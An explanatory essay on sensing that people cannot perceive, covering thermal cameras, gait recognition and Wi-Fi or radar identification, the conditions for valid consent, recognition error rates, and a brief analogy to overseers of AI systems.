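# Sensing that people cannot perceive or contest, and the oversight of AI

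## What does a person need in order to consent to being observed, or to object?

Imperceptible sensing is the observation of people in ways they cannot notice with their own senses. Thermal cameras register the heat a body gives off, radar and Wi-Fi equipment register how a body disturbs radio waves, and software can identify a person by their walk in ordinary video. Some of this equipment is already common. *Privacy in Thermal Imaging* notes that airports and train stations made heavy use of thermal cameras during the COVID-19 pandemic to find infected travellers. Researchers and manufacturers now propose similar sensors for streets and stations, often as a less intrusive alternative to video. This is a problem for ethics and law because most protections against unwanted observation assume that the people observed can find out about it.

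### A camera and a router

A woman leaves her phone at home and walks past a café with a camera over the door and a Wi-Fi router inside. Someone could use either one to recognise her, though the router is the more surprising. The evidence that a router could do this comes from laboratory experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. According to KIT's press release *The Spy Who Came in from the WiFi* (2025), a body in the path of radio waves alters them, and a computer that records the traffic between a router and other people's devices can learn to tell one body from another.

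A woman who sees a camera can't tell whether it is running, or whether software compares her face with a list, but she knows what cameras are for and can act on that. She can turn her head, cross the road, or go in and ask the camera's owner who keeps the recordings. If somebody later uses the footage to accuse her, she knows it exists and can ask to see it.

The router gives her much less to go on. She probably doesn't see it, and if she did, she would correctly take it for a box that provides internet access. She may think she is safe because she isn't carrying a phone, but KIT warns that other people's active devices are enough. She could stay out of range by taking another street, but she sees no reason to. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025), the paper behind the press release, explains that Wi-Fi devices regularly send the router unencrypted reports on the state of the radio channel.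 Anyone in range can record those reports with ordinary hardware, without the network password and without transmitting anything. The café's owner may therefore know nothing about it and, if asked, give a sincere but wrong answer. The three researchers call the result an "inverse panopticon". In Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design, inmates behave as if watched because they might be, whereas here people are watched but behave as if they aren't. Morsbach concedes that, for now, a spy or criminal would find it easier to break into a security camera or a video doorbell.

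To consent to being observed, or to object, a person needs to be able to notice, understand, refuse and contest the observation. Noticing means perceiving with one's own senses that observation is going on. Understanding means knowing who is observing, what they measure and what conclusions the data allow. Refusing means preventing or stopping the observation without suffering serious consequences. Contesting means challenging an observation, or a conclusion drawn from it, before someone who can change the outcome.

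Each ability depends on the one before. A person who doesn't notice that she is being observed can't ask about it unless somebody tells her. If she notices but misunderstands, she will refuse the wrong thing. The Karlsruhe researchers imagine protesters who leave their phones at home and keep away from cameras, then walk past a café's router without thinking about it. Contesting depends less on refusing, since people do dispute recordings they had no chance to avoid, as motorists do with speeding fines. But a request that she can turn down gives the subject a date, a named counterpart and a record of her refusal. Without such a request, she first learns of the observation from its consequences, if at all.

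People tend to use "noticing" to cover noticing a device, noticing that it is sensing, and understanding what its measurements can reveal. Someone can notice a device without noticing that it is sensing, as with the router. They can also notice that it is sensing without knowing what inferences it allows, meaning conclusions drawn from its measurements, such as a person's identity, age or heart rate. This lack of understanding is common. Windl, Akgul and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people about radio sensing for *Privacy Solution or Menace?*, and most did not at first know everything it can do.

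The overseer of an AI system is the person responsible for checking it and able to correct or stop it. The same four questions apply to the overseer whenever the system perceives, acts or reasons through channels the overseer cannot check. Overseers have authority that a passer-by lacks, but they still cannot correct an error they don't notice or judge a conclusion whose basis they don't understand.

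### Why people fail to notice

Observation escapes notice for different reasons, and the reason matters, because it decides what would help. There are four kinds of case:

1. The signal lies outside the human senses. Body heat at a distance and radio waves are the main examples. A thermal camera turns heat into a false-colour picture precisely because human eyes cannot see the original.
2. The signal is visible, but it carries a pattern that nobody reads unaided. Gait, the way a person walks, is in plain view. A friend may recognise it across a car park, yet no human observer could pick one stranger out of thousands by it, and software sometimes can.
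3. The signal is ordinary, but the sensor is too far away to see. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes a system that combines face, body shape and gait to identify people in video taken from a distance or from above.
4. People know the device for another purpose. The router is the clearest example.

Todt, Kablo and colleagues point out in *The city isn't uploading me to TikTok* that face and gait are the two traits best known for being sensed from far away and potentially without consent, whereas taking a fingerprint requires the subject's touch. This is why face and gait come up repeatedly here.

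The kinds overlap. The café's router looks innocent and also uses a signal people cannot perceive. A label would address only its appearance. A label would do little about gait analysis, because people already see the camera but have no explanation of what their gait can reveal. For a lens several hundred metres away, there is hardly anywhere to put a label.

### What valid consent requires

Philosophers have worked out the conditions of consent most carefully in medicine, where a patient's agreement makes the difference between surgery and assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry sets out the usual view that consent counts when it is informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of deciding. A person also consents to someone else doing something to them *under a certain description*, so a customer who joins the café's network has agreed to internet access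 but not to being identified by the same box.

Being informed requires that someone disclose the relevant facts and that the subject understand them. In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich describe the standard view that the duty to disclose exists because valid consent requires understanding. They also report that participants in clinical research often understand key points poorly, which on the standard view would make much of their consent invalid. Some philosophers reply that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. The dispute makes no difference for the woman outside the café, because she had neither the facts nor the opportunity to understand them.

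Consent is not voluntary if it is coerced, which roughly means that someone threatens to make the person seriously worse off unless they agree. What the literature calls "no choice" situations, in which nobody makes a threat but every alternative is bad, are harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares a poor patient, who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial, with a rich patient whose only cure has unpleasant side effects. If a lack of alternatives invalidated the poor patient's consent, it would seem to invalidate the rich patient's too, which is absurd. One proposed answer is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly removes options. By that test, consent is more doubtful when a city fits sensors to the only footpath to the station than when a new club makes them a condition of entry, because the commuters lose an unmonitored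 route they already had.

Silence can sometimes count as consent. A patient who holds out an arm for a needle has consented without a word, because the patient can see the needle and everyone knows what holding out an arm means in a clinic. There is no similar convention that walking down a street signals consent to being observed.

European law is stricter still. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the law, reads "free" as real choice and control. Under its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), consent is invalid if people cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. The Board doubts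 that public authorities and employers can usually rely on consent, because people can seldom refuse them freely. In one of its examples of a real choice, a film crew plans to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks the staff who sit there for consent. Those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere until the filming ends.

The Board's newer summary, the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), adds that silence and inactivity never amount to consent, that withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, and that the use of sensitive data such as biometrics requires an express statement where it rests on consent. Scrolling through a web page doesn't count either. If scrolling is too ambiguous, strolling past a café is hopeless. (Consent is only one of six lawful grounds for handling personal data, so an operator without it is not automatically breaking the law.)

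Consent to Wi-Fi sensing is still possible, and the Karlsruhe researchers obtained it. They recruited 197 people, told them in writing that the study would record biometric data, let them withdraw at any time and paid them 15 euros. They asked separately whether other scientists could use the recordings, and 16 said no. Not all gait research meets that standard. Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) note in *MultiGait* that some large collections consist of footage from public places, where signs were the only notice passers-by received, and they question how far that amounts to voluntary and informed participation.

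People can reasonably look at one another all day without formal consent, but some kinds of observation require it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a doctor who studies a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk without asking may do nothing wrong, while an intimate examination without consent is a serious wrong. The need for consent grows with the risk, the privacy of what the procedure exposes and the practitioner's conflicts of interest. By that measure, a café that uses radio signals to count passers-by needs little consent from them, but it needs much more if it recognises the same woman on Tuesday and again on Friday. Whether secret observation wrongs people who never learn of it is a separate question.

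### How a system comes to recognise someone

To understand or contest a match, a person needs some idea of how software produces one. Developers first train a model on many labelled examples, adjusting it until its output separates one person from another. For faces, this has taken huge image collections, which developers often acquired without the consent of the people shown, according to the US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Consent can therefore be missing long before a system is used to observe anyone.

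The trained model turns each new image into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Enrolment means recording a labelled sample of a person so that the system can recognise them later, and the set of enrolled people is the gallery. When a camera captures an unknown face, the software compares the face's template with those in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. A score counts as a match if it reaches a threshold, which the system's owner sets to implement a policy, according to slides by Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

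A person can be enrolled in a recognition system without a photograph, a name or their knowledge. Todt and colleagues describe how an eavesdropper could do this by Wi-Fi. On days when a woman carries her phone, the eavesdropper uses its hardware address to label the radio recordings of her walking by, and trains a model on them. If she later leaves the phone at home as a precaution, the model can still link her to the earlier recordings, even if the eavesdropper doesn't know who she is.

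When someone who isn't enrolled walks past, the result depends on the system's task. Closed-set identification assumes that the sample belongs to an enrolled person and picks the one who fits best. Open-set identification must also allow for no match. Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, give the common rule, which accepts the highest-scoring person only if the score clears a threshold. Suppose a stranger scores 0.41 against Anna, 0.38 against Ben and 0.22 against Carla. A closed-set system returns Anna, while an open-set system with a threshold of 0.6 returns no match.

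The Wi-Fi model in *BFId* is closed-set, meaning its last step divides its output among the people it was trained on, so it identifies a stranger as one of them. An accuracy score from such a test is a useful measure of how well the model distinguishes known people, but it doesn't measure how the model would treat strangers.

Real searches are nearly always open-set. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that an investigator with a blurred still can't know whether the person in it was ever enrolled. If the person was not, every name the search returns is wrong, and the worst outcome is a wrongful arrest. Yao and colleagues measure open-set performance at a setting where 1% of searches for unenrolled people produce a false match. At that rate, a system that scans 1,000 unenrolled passers-by a day raises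 about ten false alerts. If two enrolled people also walk past and the system catches both, about ten of the twelve alerts are wrong. Some enrolled people draw high scores from strangers more often than others do, so a single threshold for everyone gives them a disproportionate share of false matches.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more true matches. A good threshold is also hard to set in advance, because scores shift with image quality. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold using good police photographs, then degraded the images they searched with. In the worst conditions, the system still rejected nearly all the unenrolled people but accepted fewer than 2% of the enrolled ones. Their alternative is to run ten separately trained matchers and trust a name only when all ten return it. This works far better with poor images, but even with sharp photographs and a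 gallery of 12,926 people, all ten returned the same wrong person for roughly 6% of the unenrolled. The matchers shared a design and training images and differed only in their starting weights, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. To contest such a match, a person would need to know what the matchers have in common, the threshold, the image quality and the gallery size, all of which the operator holds.

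## How do thermal cameras and gait recognition read people at a distance?

Thermal cameras detect a person's presence very well, but there is much less evidence that they can identify the person. Gait recognition software is designed to identify people, and its success varies enormously with clothing, light, distance and place.

### How a thermal camera works

Every object gives off radiation because it is warm. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that leaves each square metre of its surface:

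*M* = *εσT*⁴

Here *T* is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) and *σ* is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, *ε*, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the surface's radiation as a fraction of what an ideal emitter would emit at the same temperature.

Suppose a woman whose skin is at 33 °C stands in front of a wall at 20 °C. If both are ideal emitters, with an emissivity of 1, her skin (306 kelvin) radiates 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 306⁴, or about 497 watts per square metre, and the wall (293 kelvin) radiates about 418. Her skin is only 4% warmer than the wall in kelvin, but it gives off 19% more power because emission rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. A thermal camera therefore shows her as a bright figure against a dark background.

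People cannot see this radiation directly because its wavelength is too long. By Wien's law, the peak wavelength in micrometres is 2,898 divided by the temperature in kelvin. For skin, that is about 9.5 micrometres, while human eyes respond to roughly 0.4 to 0.7. According to *VTF900* (2026), which presents paired thermal and visible-light face images of 900 people, researchers' thermal sensors use two bands, 3 to 5 micrometres and 8 to 14 micrometres. The peak for skin falls inside the longer band.

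Treating skin and a painted wall as ideal emitters causes little error, since skin has an emissivity of about 0.98 and most painted walls are above 0.9. Polished metal can be below 0.1. It emits little heat of its own and mostly reflects the heat of its surroundings, so a shiny kettle full of boiling water can look cool. The camera measures only radiation, and its software calculates a temperature by assuming an emissivity, so the temperature will be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

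People emit the radiation that a thermal camera records, so the camera needs no lamp and works in complete darkness. It cannot record people through ordinary window glass, which lets visible light through but blocks radiation near 10 micrometres. From outside a café, it would show the temperature of the window pane, not the customers behind it. It cannot record people through walls either, because it detects only the heat of the wall's outer surface. A person in the room behind does not warm that surface enough to show, but a strong and lasting heat source, such as a bank of lamps, can. Police have drawn conclusions about the insides of houses from such warm patches, and the highest courts of the United States and Canada considered the practice in the Kyllo and Tessling cases.

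Many "infrared" security cameras light the scene with a near-infrared lamp and record the reflection, whereas thermal cameras record the heat that skin gives off. *MMGait* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of walks recorded with five kinds of sensor, used a near-infrared camera that works at 0.94 micrometres, a tenth of the wavelength at which skin gives off heat. Like thermal cameras, near-infrared cameras work in the dark, but their pictures look like black-and-white photographs.

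### Who is it?

A cheap thermal sensor can easily detect a person. *A computer vision-based model for occupancy detection using low-resolution thermal images* (2025) describes a model developed on 4,836 images of occupied and empty spaces, including some where the occupant was side-on or had a hand or a bottle in front of the face. On the images used to check the model, precision (the share of detections that were right) and recall (the share of people present that the model detected) were both close to 100%. Those images came from the same collection as the training images, so the model may be less accurate in a different building.

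Recognising a particular face is harder, because the software usually has to match a thermal image against a gallery of ordinary photographs. The two show different patterns, since a photograph records reflected light and a thermal image records emitted heat. *VTF900* identifies this mismatch as the main challenge in the field. Thermal images of faces are also scarce, so some researchers now generate artificial ones. A face's heat pattern also changes with exercise and cold air, unlike the distance between the eyes. Identification is still possible, but an accuracy figure for ordinary face recognition cannot be assumed to hold for a thermal camera.

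A thermal camera can also record a person's gait. Hou and colleagues mention CASIA-C, an older dataset of people filmed at night in thermal infrared. Gait recognition usually begins by separating the body from its background, which is easier when the body stands out brightly.

### From a video to a ranked list

Most gait systems work in five steps:

1. **Tracking.** Software finds the people in each frame and follows each one from frame to frame, drawing a box around them.
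2. **Simplifying.** A second model cuts the body out of the background and leaves a white silhouette on black, often only 64 pixels high. Some systems estimate the positions of the joints instead, or fit a three-dimensional model of the body.
3. **Describing.** A trained network turns the sequence of silhouettes into a template, a list of numbers like the ones that face recognition software compares. The network that Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DPAGait*, describe produces a grid of 256 by 16, or 4,096 numbers.
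4. **Comparing.** The system measures how far this list is from the list for each enrolled walk.
5. **Ranking.** It sorts the enrolled people from the nearest to the farthest.

The usual measure of success is rank-1 accuracy, which *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines as the percentage of searches in which the system ranks the right person first. It is normally a closed-set measure, so it doesn't test how the system handles people who aren't in the database.

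A silhouette shows a person's build as well as their movement, so "gait recognition" is partly recognition of body shape. How much the movement contributes is not settled. In a comparison that Lin and colleagues compiled, the best system that uses only joints scores 38.1% on the Gait3D test, while a good silhouette system scores 74.4%. On the GREW test, the same two systems score 77.4% and 77.7%. Faking a limp may not be enough to hide someone, because it does not change the width of their shoulders.

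### What the benchmarks show

For years researchers measured progress in gait recognition on CASIA-B, a dataset of 124 people filmed indoors from 11 angles. The model in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) scores 95.7% on it, which leaves little room for improvement. But CASIA-B was always a poor guide to performance in real-world conditions. GaitSet, a well-known method from 2019, scores 84.2% on CASIA-B and 36.7% on Gait3D, which was filmed outside the laboratory.

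Gait3D comes from 39 surveillance cameras in a supermarket, and its standard test covers 1,000 people. GREW is larger, with 882 cameras and 6,000 people in its test. Scores on both have risen quickly. A silhouette method in *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) reached 78.3% on Gait3D and 81.2% on GREW. By November 2026 the best figures in Lin and colleagues' tables were 85.6% and 85.8%, from systems that add information about joints or body parts to the silhouette. On CCGR-MINI, a smaller test that combines many viewpoints and walking conditions, a larger version of the model that scores 95.7% on CASIA-B gets only 41.5%.

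All these figures depend on how closely the search footage resembles the enrolled footage. *Walking Further* (2026) measured the effect of distance by enrolling people from daytime recordings at 10 metres and searching with recordings from farther away. The table below compares its results for a standard silhouette method with the effects of clothing, light and training footage. Each row gives one method's rank-1 accuracy in an easier and a harder case.

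| What changes | Easier case | Harder case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 91.4%, normal walk | 64.8%, changed clothes | *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* |
| Light | 91.4%, normal walk | 29.6%, at night | *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* |
| Distance, by day | 67.9%, at 20 m | 33.8%, at 50 m | *Walking Further* |
| Distance, at night | 41.6%, at 20 m | 13.2%, at 50 m | *Walking Further* |
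| Training footage | 81.6%, from the same supermarket | 26.3%, from elsewhere | Lin and colleagues |

The last row is probably the most important for anyone who wants to buy such a system. In both cases the system had to recognise people it had never met in training, but the place, the cameras and the way people moved through the scene were different. A supplier's benchmark score comes from the easier case, and accuracy at a new site may be closer to the harder one until somebody retrains the model on footage from there.

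Darkness offers less protection than the table suggests. Silhouette methods fail at night because ordinary cameras give them poor silhouettes, but lidar scanners measure shape with their own laser pulses and avoid this problem. In a comparison in *Walking Further*, a lidar method scores 92.2% on the same night-time test where a standard silhouette method scores 25.8%. Lidar does worse at long range because few pulses hit a distant body. At 50 metres, the lidar method scores only 12.6% by day. A system that combines lidar with a colour camera scores 74.4% at that distance by day, but only 17.1% at night.

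The effects of viewpoint and elapsed time are harder to isolate. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers outdoors at distances of up to 100 metres, in two sessions several weeks apart, with funding from the European border agency Frontex among others. They enrolled each person from one normal walk in the first session, searched with walks from the second, and compared only walks in different directions. None of the four existing gait models they tested averaged above 29%, even for normal walking. One of them, DeepGaitV2, scores 77.7% on GREW, the dataset it was trained on. Carrying a bag, phoning or changing jackets usually lowered scores by a few more points. Three of the four models did worse with a ground-level camera that moved between sessions than with a third-floor camera that stayed in place, but DeepGaitV2 did better. The weeks between sessions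 must account for some of the errors, but clothes, weather and angles also changed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The Australian government's Defence Science and Technology Group (2021) says that crowds, a person's health and deliberate alteration, which it calls "gait spoofing", can also change how someone walks.

### A hundred metres and beyond

At long range, a good lens can matter more than gait for recognising someone. In the footage that Komaty and colleagues took at 100 metres without zoom, a face is about 18 by 22 pixels, with four pixels between the pupils. From the third floor, all four face recognition models they tested did little better than chance. With an optical zoom at the same distance, the face is about 210 by 250 pixels, and the models failed to match the right person in fewer than 2% of attempts when thresholds were set for 1% false matches. The volunteers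 had stopped and faced the camera for several seconds, which passers-by don't usually do. Even so, a camera too far away for people to notice may still be able to recognise them.

The largest effort to identify people from far away is BRIAR, short for Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began it in November 2021. IARPA's *BRIAR SlickSheet* (2025) lists counterterrorism, border security and the protection of critical infrastructure among its intended uses. The program uses footage taken from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones as high as 400 metres. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, describes identification from the air as very difficult even for human viewers.

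In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, one of the two main BRIAR teams, tested their system on distant or elevated video of 424 people, with galleries of about 880 people each. The closed-set score is the share of searches that put the right person among the top 20 names. The open-set score is the share of enrolled people the system misses when its threshold is set to allow false matches in only 1% of searches for people who aren't enrolled. In each cell below, the first number is for video in which the face is visible, and the second is for video in which the face is hidden or too blurred to use.

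| Trait | Right person in top 20 | Enrolled people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 80.0% / 42.9% | 57.1% / 82.5% |
| Gait | 93.2% / 90.6% | 75.9% / 78.3% |
| Body shape | 82.9% / 79.1% | 83.1% / 86.6% |
| All three combined | 95.5% / 91.0% | 44.9% / 69.3% |

In closed-set tests, where the person is always in the gallery, gait recognition narrows 880 people to 20 and nearly always keeps the right one. Whether the face is visible makes little difference. The shortlist is useful to an investigator with time to check 20 names, at least 19 of which will be wrong. But the system is poor at determining whether the person is in the gallery. If two enrolled people walked past among 1,000 strangers, gait recognition alone would most likely miss both and raise about ten false alerts.

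The system has improved fast. Its predecessor, presented by the same team in 2024, put the right person in the top 20 in about half of the gait searches and missed about 97% of enrolled people. An outside body has checked only the newer system's face recognition in video. In that 2025 evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that it missed 32% of enrolled people at the same false-alarm setting, against 53% and 66% for two commercial products. The gait figures come from the developers' own tests.

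The BRIAR gallery also includes recordings that few operators have, made of the enrolled people indoors, from several angles, under controlled conditions. Governments hold a face photograph of nearly everyone with a passport, but hardly anyone has enrolled their walk. Komaty and colleagues consider high-quality gait enrolment impractical even for travellers who register in advance, so they used ordinary surveillance footage as the gallery. For now, gait is better suited to linking two recordings of the same unknown person than to naming a stranger.

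### Police, courts and vendors' numbers

The best-documented commercial system comes from Watrix, a Beijing company. According to Biometric Update's *Chinese police using Watrix gait biometrics as company plans major funding round*, police in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing had tested it by early 2019, and the company put its range at 50 metres. Its co-founder, Huang Yongzhen, gave an accuracy of over 96% "at the laboratory level" in South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix*. This is the company's own figure, but it may well be true, since several published methods from those years scored about as high on normal walks in CASIA-B. The scores on Gait3D show that such laboratory results are a poor guide to accuracy on the street. The newspaper also repeats the assurance that fake limps won't fool the system, but the Australian defence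 researchers count deliberate changes of gait as an open problem.

The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026) describes how Indian police arrested a man over an attack on an 82-year-old woman after studying the walk of a figure in footage from more than 80 cameras. The officers also used "AI tools and technical data", but the article doesn't make clear whether a program matched the walk or officers did so by eye. The difference matters to the accused because a defence lawyer can ask about a program's threshold and error rate, while an officer's impression may have neither.

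Biometric Update's *Gait body structure biometrics accepted as court evidence in EU murder case* reports that a court in a European murder case admitted a match based on gait and body structure. Cursor Insight, a company that performs such analyses, claims an equal error rate of 1.7% from a single step. This means that when the system is set so that the rates of false matches and missed matches are equal, 1.7% of comparisons between different people come out as matches. That is a small risk with three suspects, but a search of 10,000 people would produce about 170 false matches. The company says that more steps bring the accuracy to around 99%, and compares the method to fingerprints.

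Ivan Birch, a forensic gait analyst, is much more cautious. In Biometric Update's *Gait analysis forensics following other biometrics into the courtroom*, an account of a 2022 talk, Birch says it is "not true in the forensic context" that gait analysis can identify individuals. Birch allows that it may be possible in a laboratory, but calls the security footage that police and local councils hold "universally poor". Both could be right, since Cursor Insight's figure comes from two datasets and Birch doubts the quality of real evidence. A court would need to know the error rate on footage similar to the footage in its case.

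### A pulse in ordinary video

Ordinary video can also reveal a person's heart rate. Each beat pushes a little more blood into the skin, and blood absorbs green light more strongly than red, so the colour of the face shifts, though too slightly for anyone to see. Software averages the colour over the face in each frame, which cancels much of the camera's noise, and then looks for a rhythm in the range of a plausible pulse. *SAMA* (2026) reports tests of one such method on five public collections of video. On handheld phone video, the average error remained above 8 beats a minute, so a true pulse of 70 could easily be measured as 62 or 78. According to the paper, this is far from good enough for clinical use unless the software gives no reading when its confidence is low. The collections also include almost nobody with dark skin. One records skin type, but for only two participants. The average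 error was 5.5 beats a minute for the lighter-skinned one and about 10 for the other, but they were filmed under different conditions, and two people are too few to show whether skin tone was the cause.

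## How can Wi-Fi and radar show who is in a room?

Radar and Wi-Fi sensors measure how a body changes radio waves, whereas cameras detect light or heat from the body. The sensors work in the dark and, at Wi-Fi frequencies, through many interior walls. They can show that somebody is in a room and often what they are doing. Identifying the person is much harder, because the software must have recorded them before, usually in the same room and from the same position.

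### What a body does to radio waves

When a radio wave meets a person, some of it bounces off, some passes through and the body absorbs the rest. A receiver in the room therefore picks up a mixture of waves that came straight from the transmitter, waves that bounced off walls and furniture, and waves that bounced off whoever is there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability*, a review of more than 200 papers, that height, weight, body composition and even clothing material change this mixture. They treat this as a problem because two people who do the same thing in the same spot can produce quite different signals, but those differences also help anyone who wants to tell the two people apart.

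Small movements change the strength of a received signal because waves that arrive together can reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose a Wi-Fi signal at 5.2 GHz, with a wavelength of about 5.8 cm, reaches a laptop both directly, with a strength of 1, and by reflecting off a woman's body, with a strength of 0.2. When the crests coincide, the laptop receives 1.2. If she moves so that the reflected path becomes 2.9 cm longer, the crests of one wave meet the troughs of the other, and the laptop receives 0.8. When she walks, the reflected path can change by nearly 50 wavelengths a second, so the signal's strength fluctuates in a pattern that depends on how her torso, arms and legs move.

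### How radar measures a breath

A radar transmits a wave and records the echo. If the surface that reflects the wave moves away by a distance Δ*d*, the wave travels Δ*d* farther on the way out and the same again on the way back. Each extra wavelength, *λ*, turns the wave's phase (its position in its cycle) through 360 degrees, or 2π radians. The change in phase is therefore

Δ*φ* = 2π × 2Δ*d* / *λ* = 4πΔ*d* / *λ*

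The wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency. It is 5 mm at 60 GHz, which some small indoor radars use, and 57.7 mm at 5.2 GHz. We assume that a breath moves the chest by 5 mm and a heartbeat by 0.3 mm, straight towards or away from the radar.

| Assumed movement | Phase change at 60 GHz | Phase change at 5.2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Breath, 5 mm | 720° (two full turns) | 62° |
| Heartbeat, 0.3 mm | 43° | 4° |

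At 60 GHz even a shallow breath is easy to detect. A heartbeat adds a much smaller ripple to the same signal, and software has to separate the two by their rhythm. At 5.2 GHz, noise can easily swamp a phase shift of 4 degrees. According to *ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026), high-resolution radar at wavelengths of a few millimetres can resolve both movements well enough to identify people who are keeping still, but it needs dedicated hardware in a suitable position.

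The same formula gives speed. A surface approaching at speed *v* shifts the phase by 2*v*/*λ* full cycles a second. At 60 GHz, that is 560 cycles a second for a torso moving at 1.4 metres a second and 1,600 for a foot swinging forward at 4 metres a second. Each part of the body produces its own frequency, which rises and falls with every step. Most radar systems that identify people rely on this "micro-Doppler" pattern, so they recognize gait without a picture.

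Radar measures distance by timing the echo. It can separate two objects if their distances differ by at least *c*/(2*B*), where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the signal. A radar that sweeps through 4 GHz can separate objects about 4 cm apart. A Wi-Fi channel is 20 to 160 MHz wide, so the smallest difference it can separate is between 7.5 metres and 94 cm. Wi-Fi therefore can't separate two people on a sofa by distance alone.

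Wi-Fi has other limitations as a radar. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Path to Diversity* that the transmitter and receiver run on separate clocks, and the drift between them corrupts the phase. A single pair of devices also has blind spots. If a person moves along an ellipse with the router at one focus and the laptop at the other, the reflected path keeps the same length and the signal hardly changes.

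### Channel state information

Wi-Fi devices already measure how their surroundings change the signal, because they have to undo those changes to read the data. Every transmission begins with a training signal that the receiver already knows. The receiver compares the signal that arrives with the known original, and the difference is the channel state information, or CSI. CSI gives the change in the signal's strength and phase for each pair of transmitting and receiving antennas, at each of the narrow frequencies that make up a Wi-Fi channel.

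Written as one complex number for the frequency *f*, the channel is a sum over all the paths that the wave takes:

*H*(*f*) = Σ *a*ₗ e^(−j2π*f*τₗ)

Path *l* contributes a wave of strength *a*ₗ with delay τₗ. The same delay produces a different phase at each frequency, so a person may weaken some frequencies and strengthen others at the same instant. This gives software far more data than a single reading of signal strength. *WhoFi* (2025) tested a Wi-Fi identification method on recordings of only 14 people, in which one short walk yields 684,000 numbers (3 antenna pairs × 114 frequencies × 2,000 packets).

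CSI is hard for an outsider to obtain. The network chip uses it internally and normally doesn't expose it, so researchers have to modify the firmware of a few suitable models. Many studies still use an Intel card released in 2008. *BFId* cites a finding that fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use allow CSI extraction. A listener with a suitable card measures only the channel between the router and their own antenna, and needs another device for each additional viewpoint.

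### Why one listener can record every report

Beamforming feedback information, or BFI, removes both obstacles. Since Wi-Fi 5, routers with several antennas have been able to concentrate a signal on the device it is meant for. They do this by adjusting the timing of each antenna so that the waves arrive in step. Only the device can measure whether they do, so it has to report back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, describe the exchange in six steps:

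1. The router announces that a measurement is coming.
2. It sends a packet that contains training signals and no data.
3. The device works out the CSI from the training signals.
4. It extracts the part that the router needs for steering.
5. It compresses that part into a short list of angles and rounds them.
6. It transmits the angles to the router without encryption, along with the average quality of the signal.

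If a router has two antennas, their waves may reach a laptop a quarter of a cycle out of step. To correct this, the router needs to know little more than one angle, 90 degrees, which the laptop reports to it. When a person walks through one of the paths, the angle needed for the correction changes, and so does the next report. Someone who records successive reports gets a trace of the person's movement, although the devices exchange them only to improve the connection.

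With more antennas, the device finds the angles by singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simpler ones. If **H** is the matrix of CSI values at one frequency, the device computes

**H** = **U** **Σ** **V**†

where † means that the matrix is transposed and its complex numbers are conjugated. The columns of **V** are the combinations of router antennas that deliver the strongest signals, in order of strength. The device keeps the first few columns, converts them to angles and discards **U**. Four router antennas and two columns give ten angles for each reported frequency.

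The device leaves the report unencrypted because, according to *BeamSense* (2023), encryption would cause excessive delays. The report is useful only while it matches the room, and the correct angles change whenever somebody moves.

Each beamforming report describes the channel between the router and the device that sent the report, wherever the listener is. In a café with ten active laptops and phones, a single listener can therefore collect ten views of the room from one chair, or from the flat upstairs if the signal reaches it. The listener needs only an ordinary network card in monitor mode, which records all traffic in range. More than half of the Wi-Fi devices in use in 2023 supported beamforming reports, and newer devices usually do. The listener can't record any reports if no device is exchanging data with the router.

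### The Karlsruhe experiment

Researchers had already used beamforming reports to detect people, locate them and classify their activities, but Todt and colleagues were the first to identify people from these reports. Most earlier attempts to identify people from CSI involved a few dozen people at most, and only one of those they reviewed had tried to distinguish more than 50. In November 2024, Todt's team recorded 197 people, mostly students in their early twenties.

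Each participant walked a fixed path back and forth, 20 times normally and 10 times each with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile and at a faster pace. One receiver faced along the path, one faced across it at hip height, one was directly above the second at 2.1 metres, and one was in the next room. The researchers recorded CSI and BFI at the same time. Because of technical faults, they could use only the CSI of 170 people and the BFI of 161.

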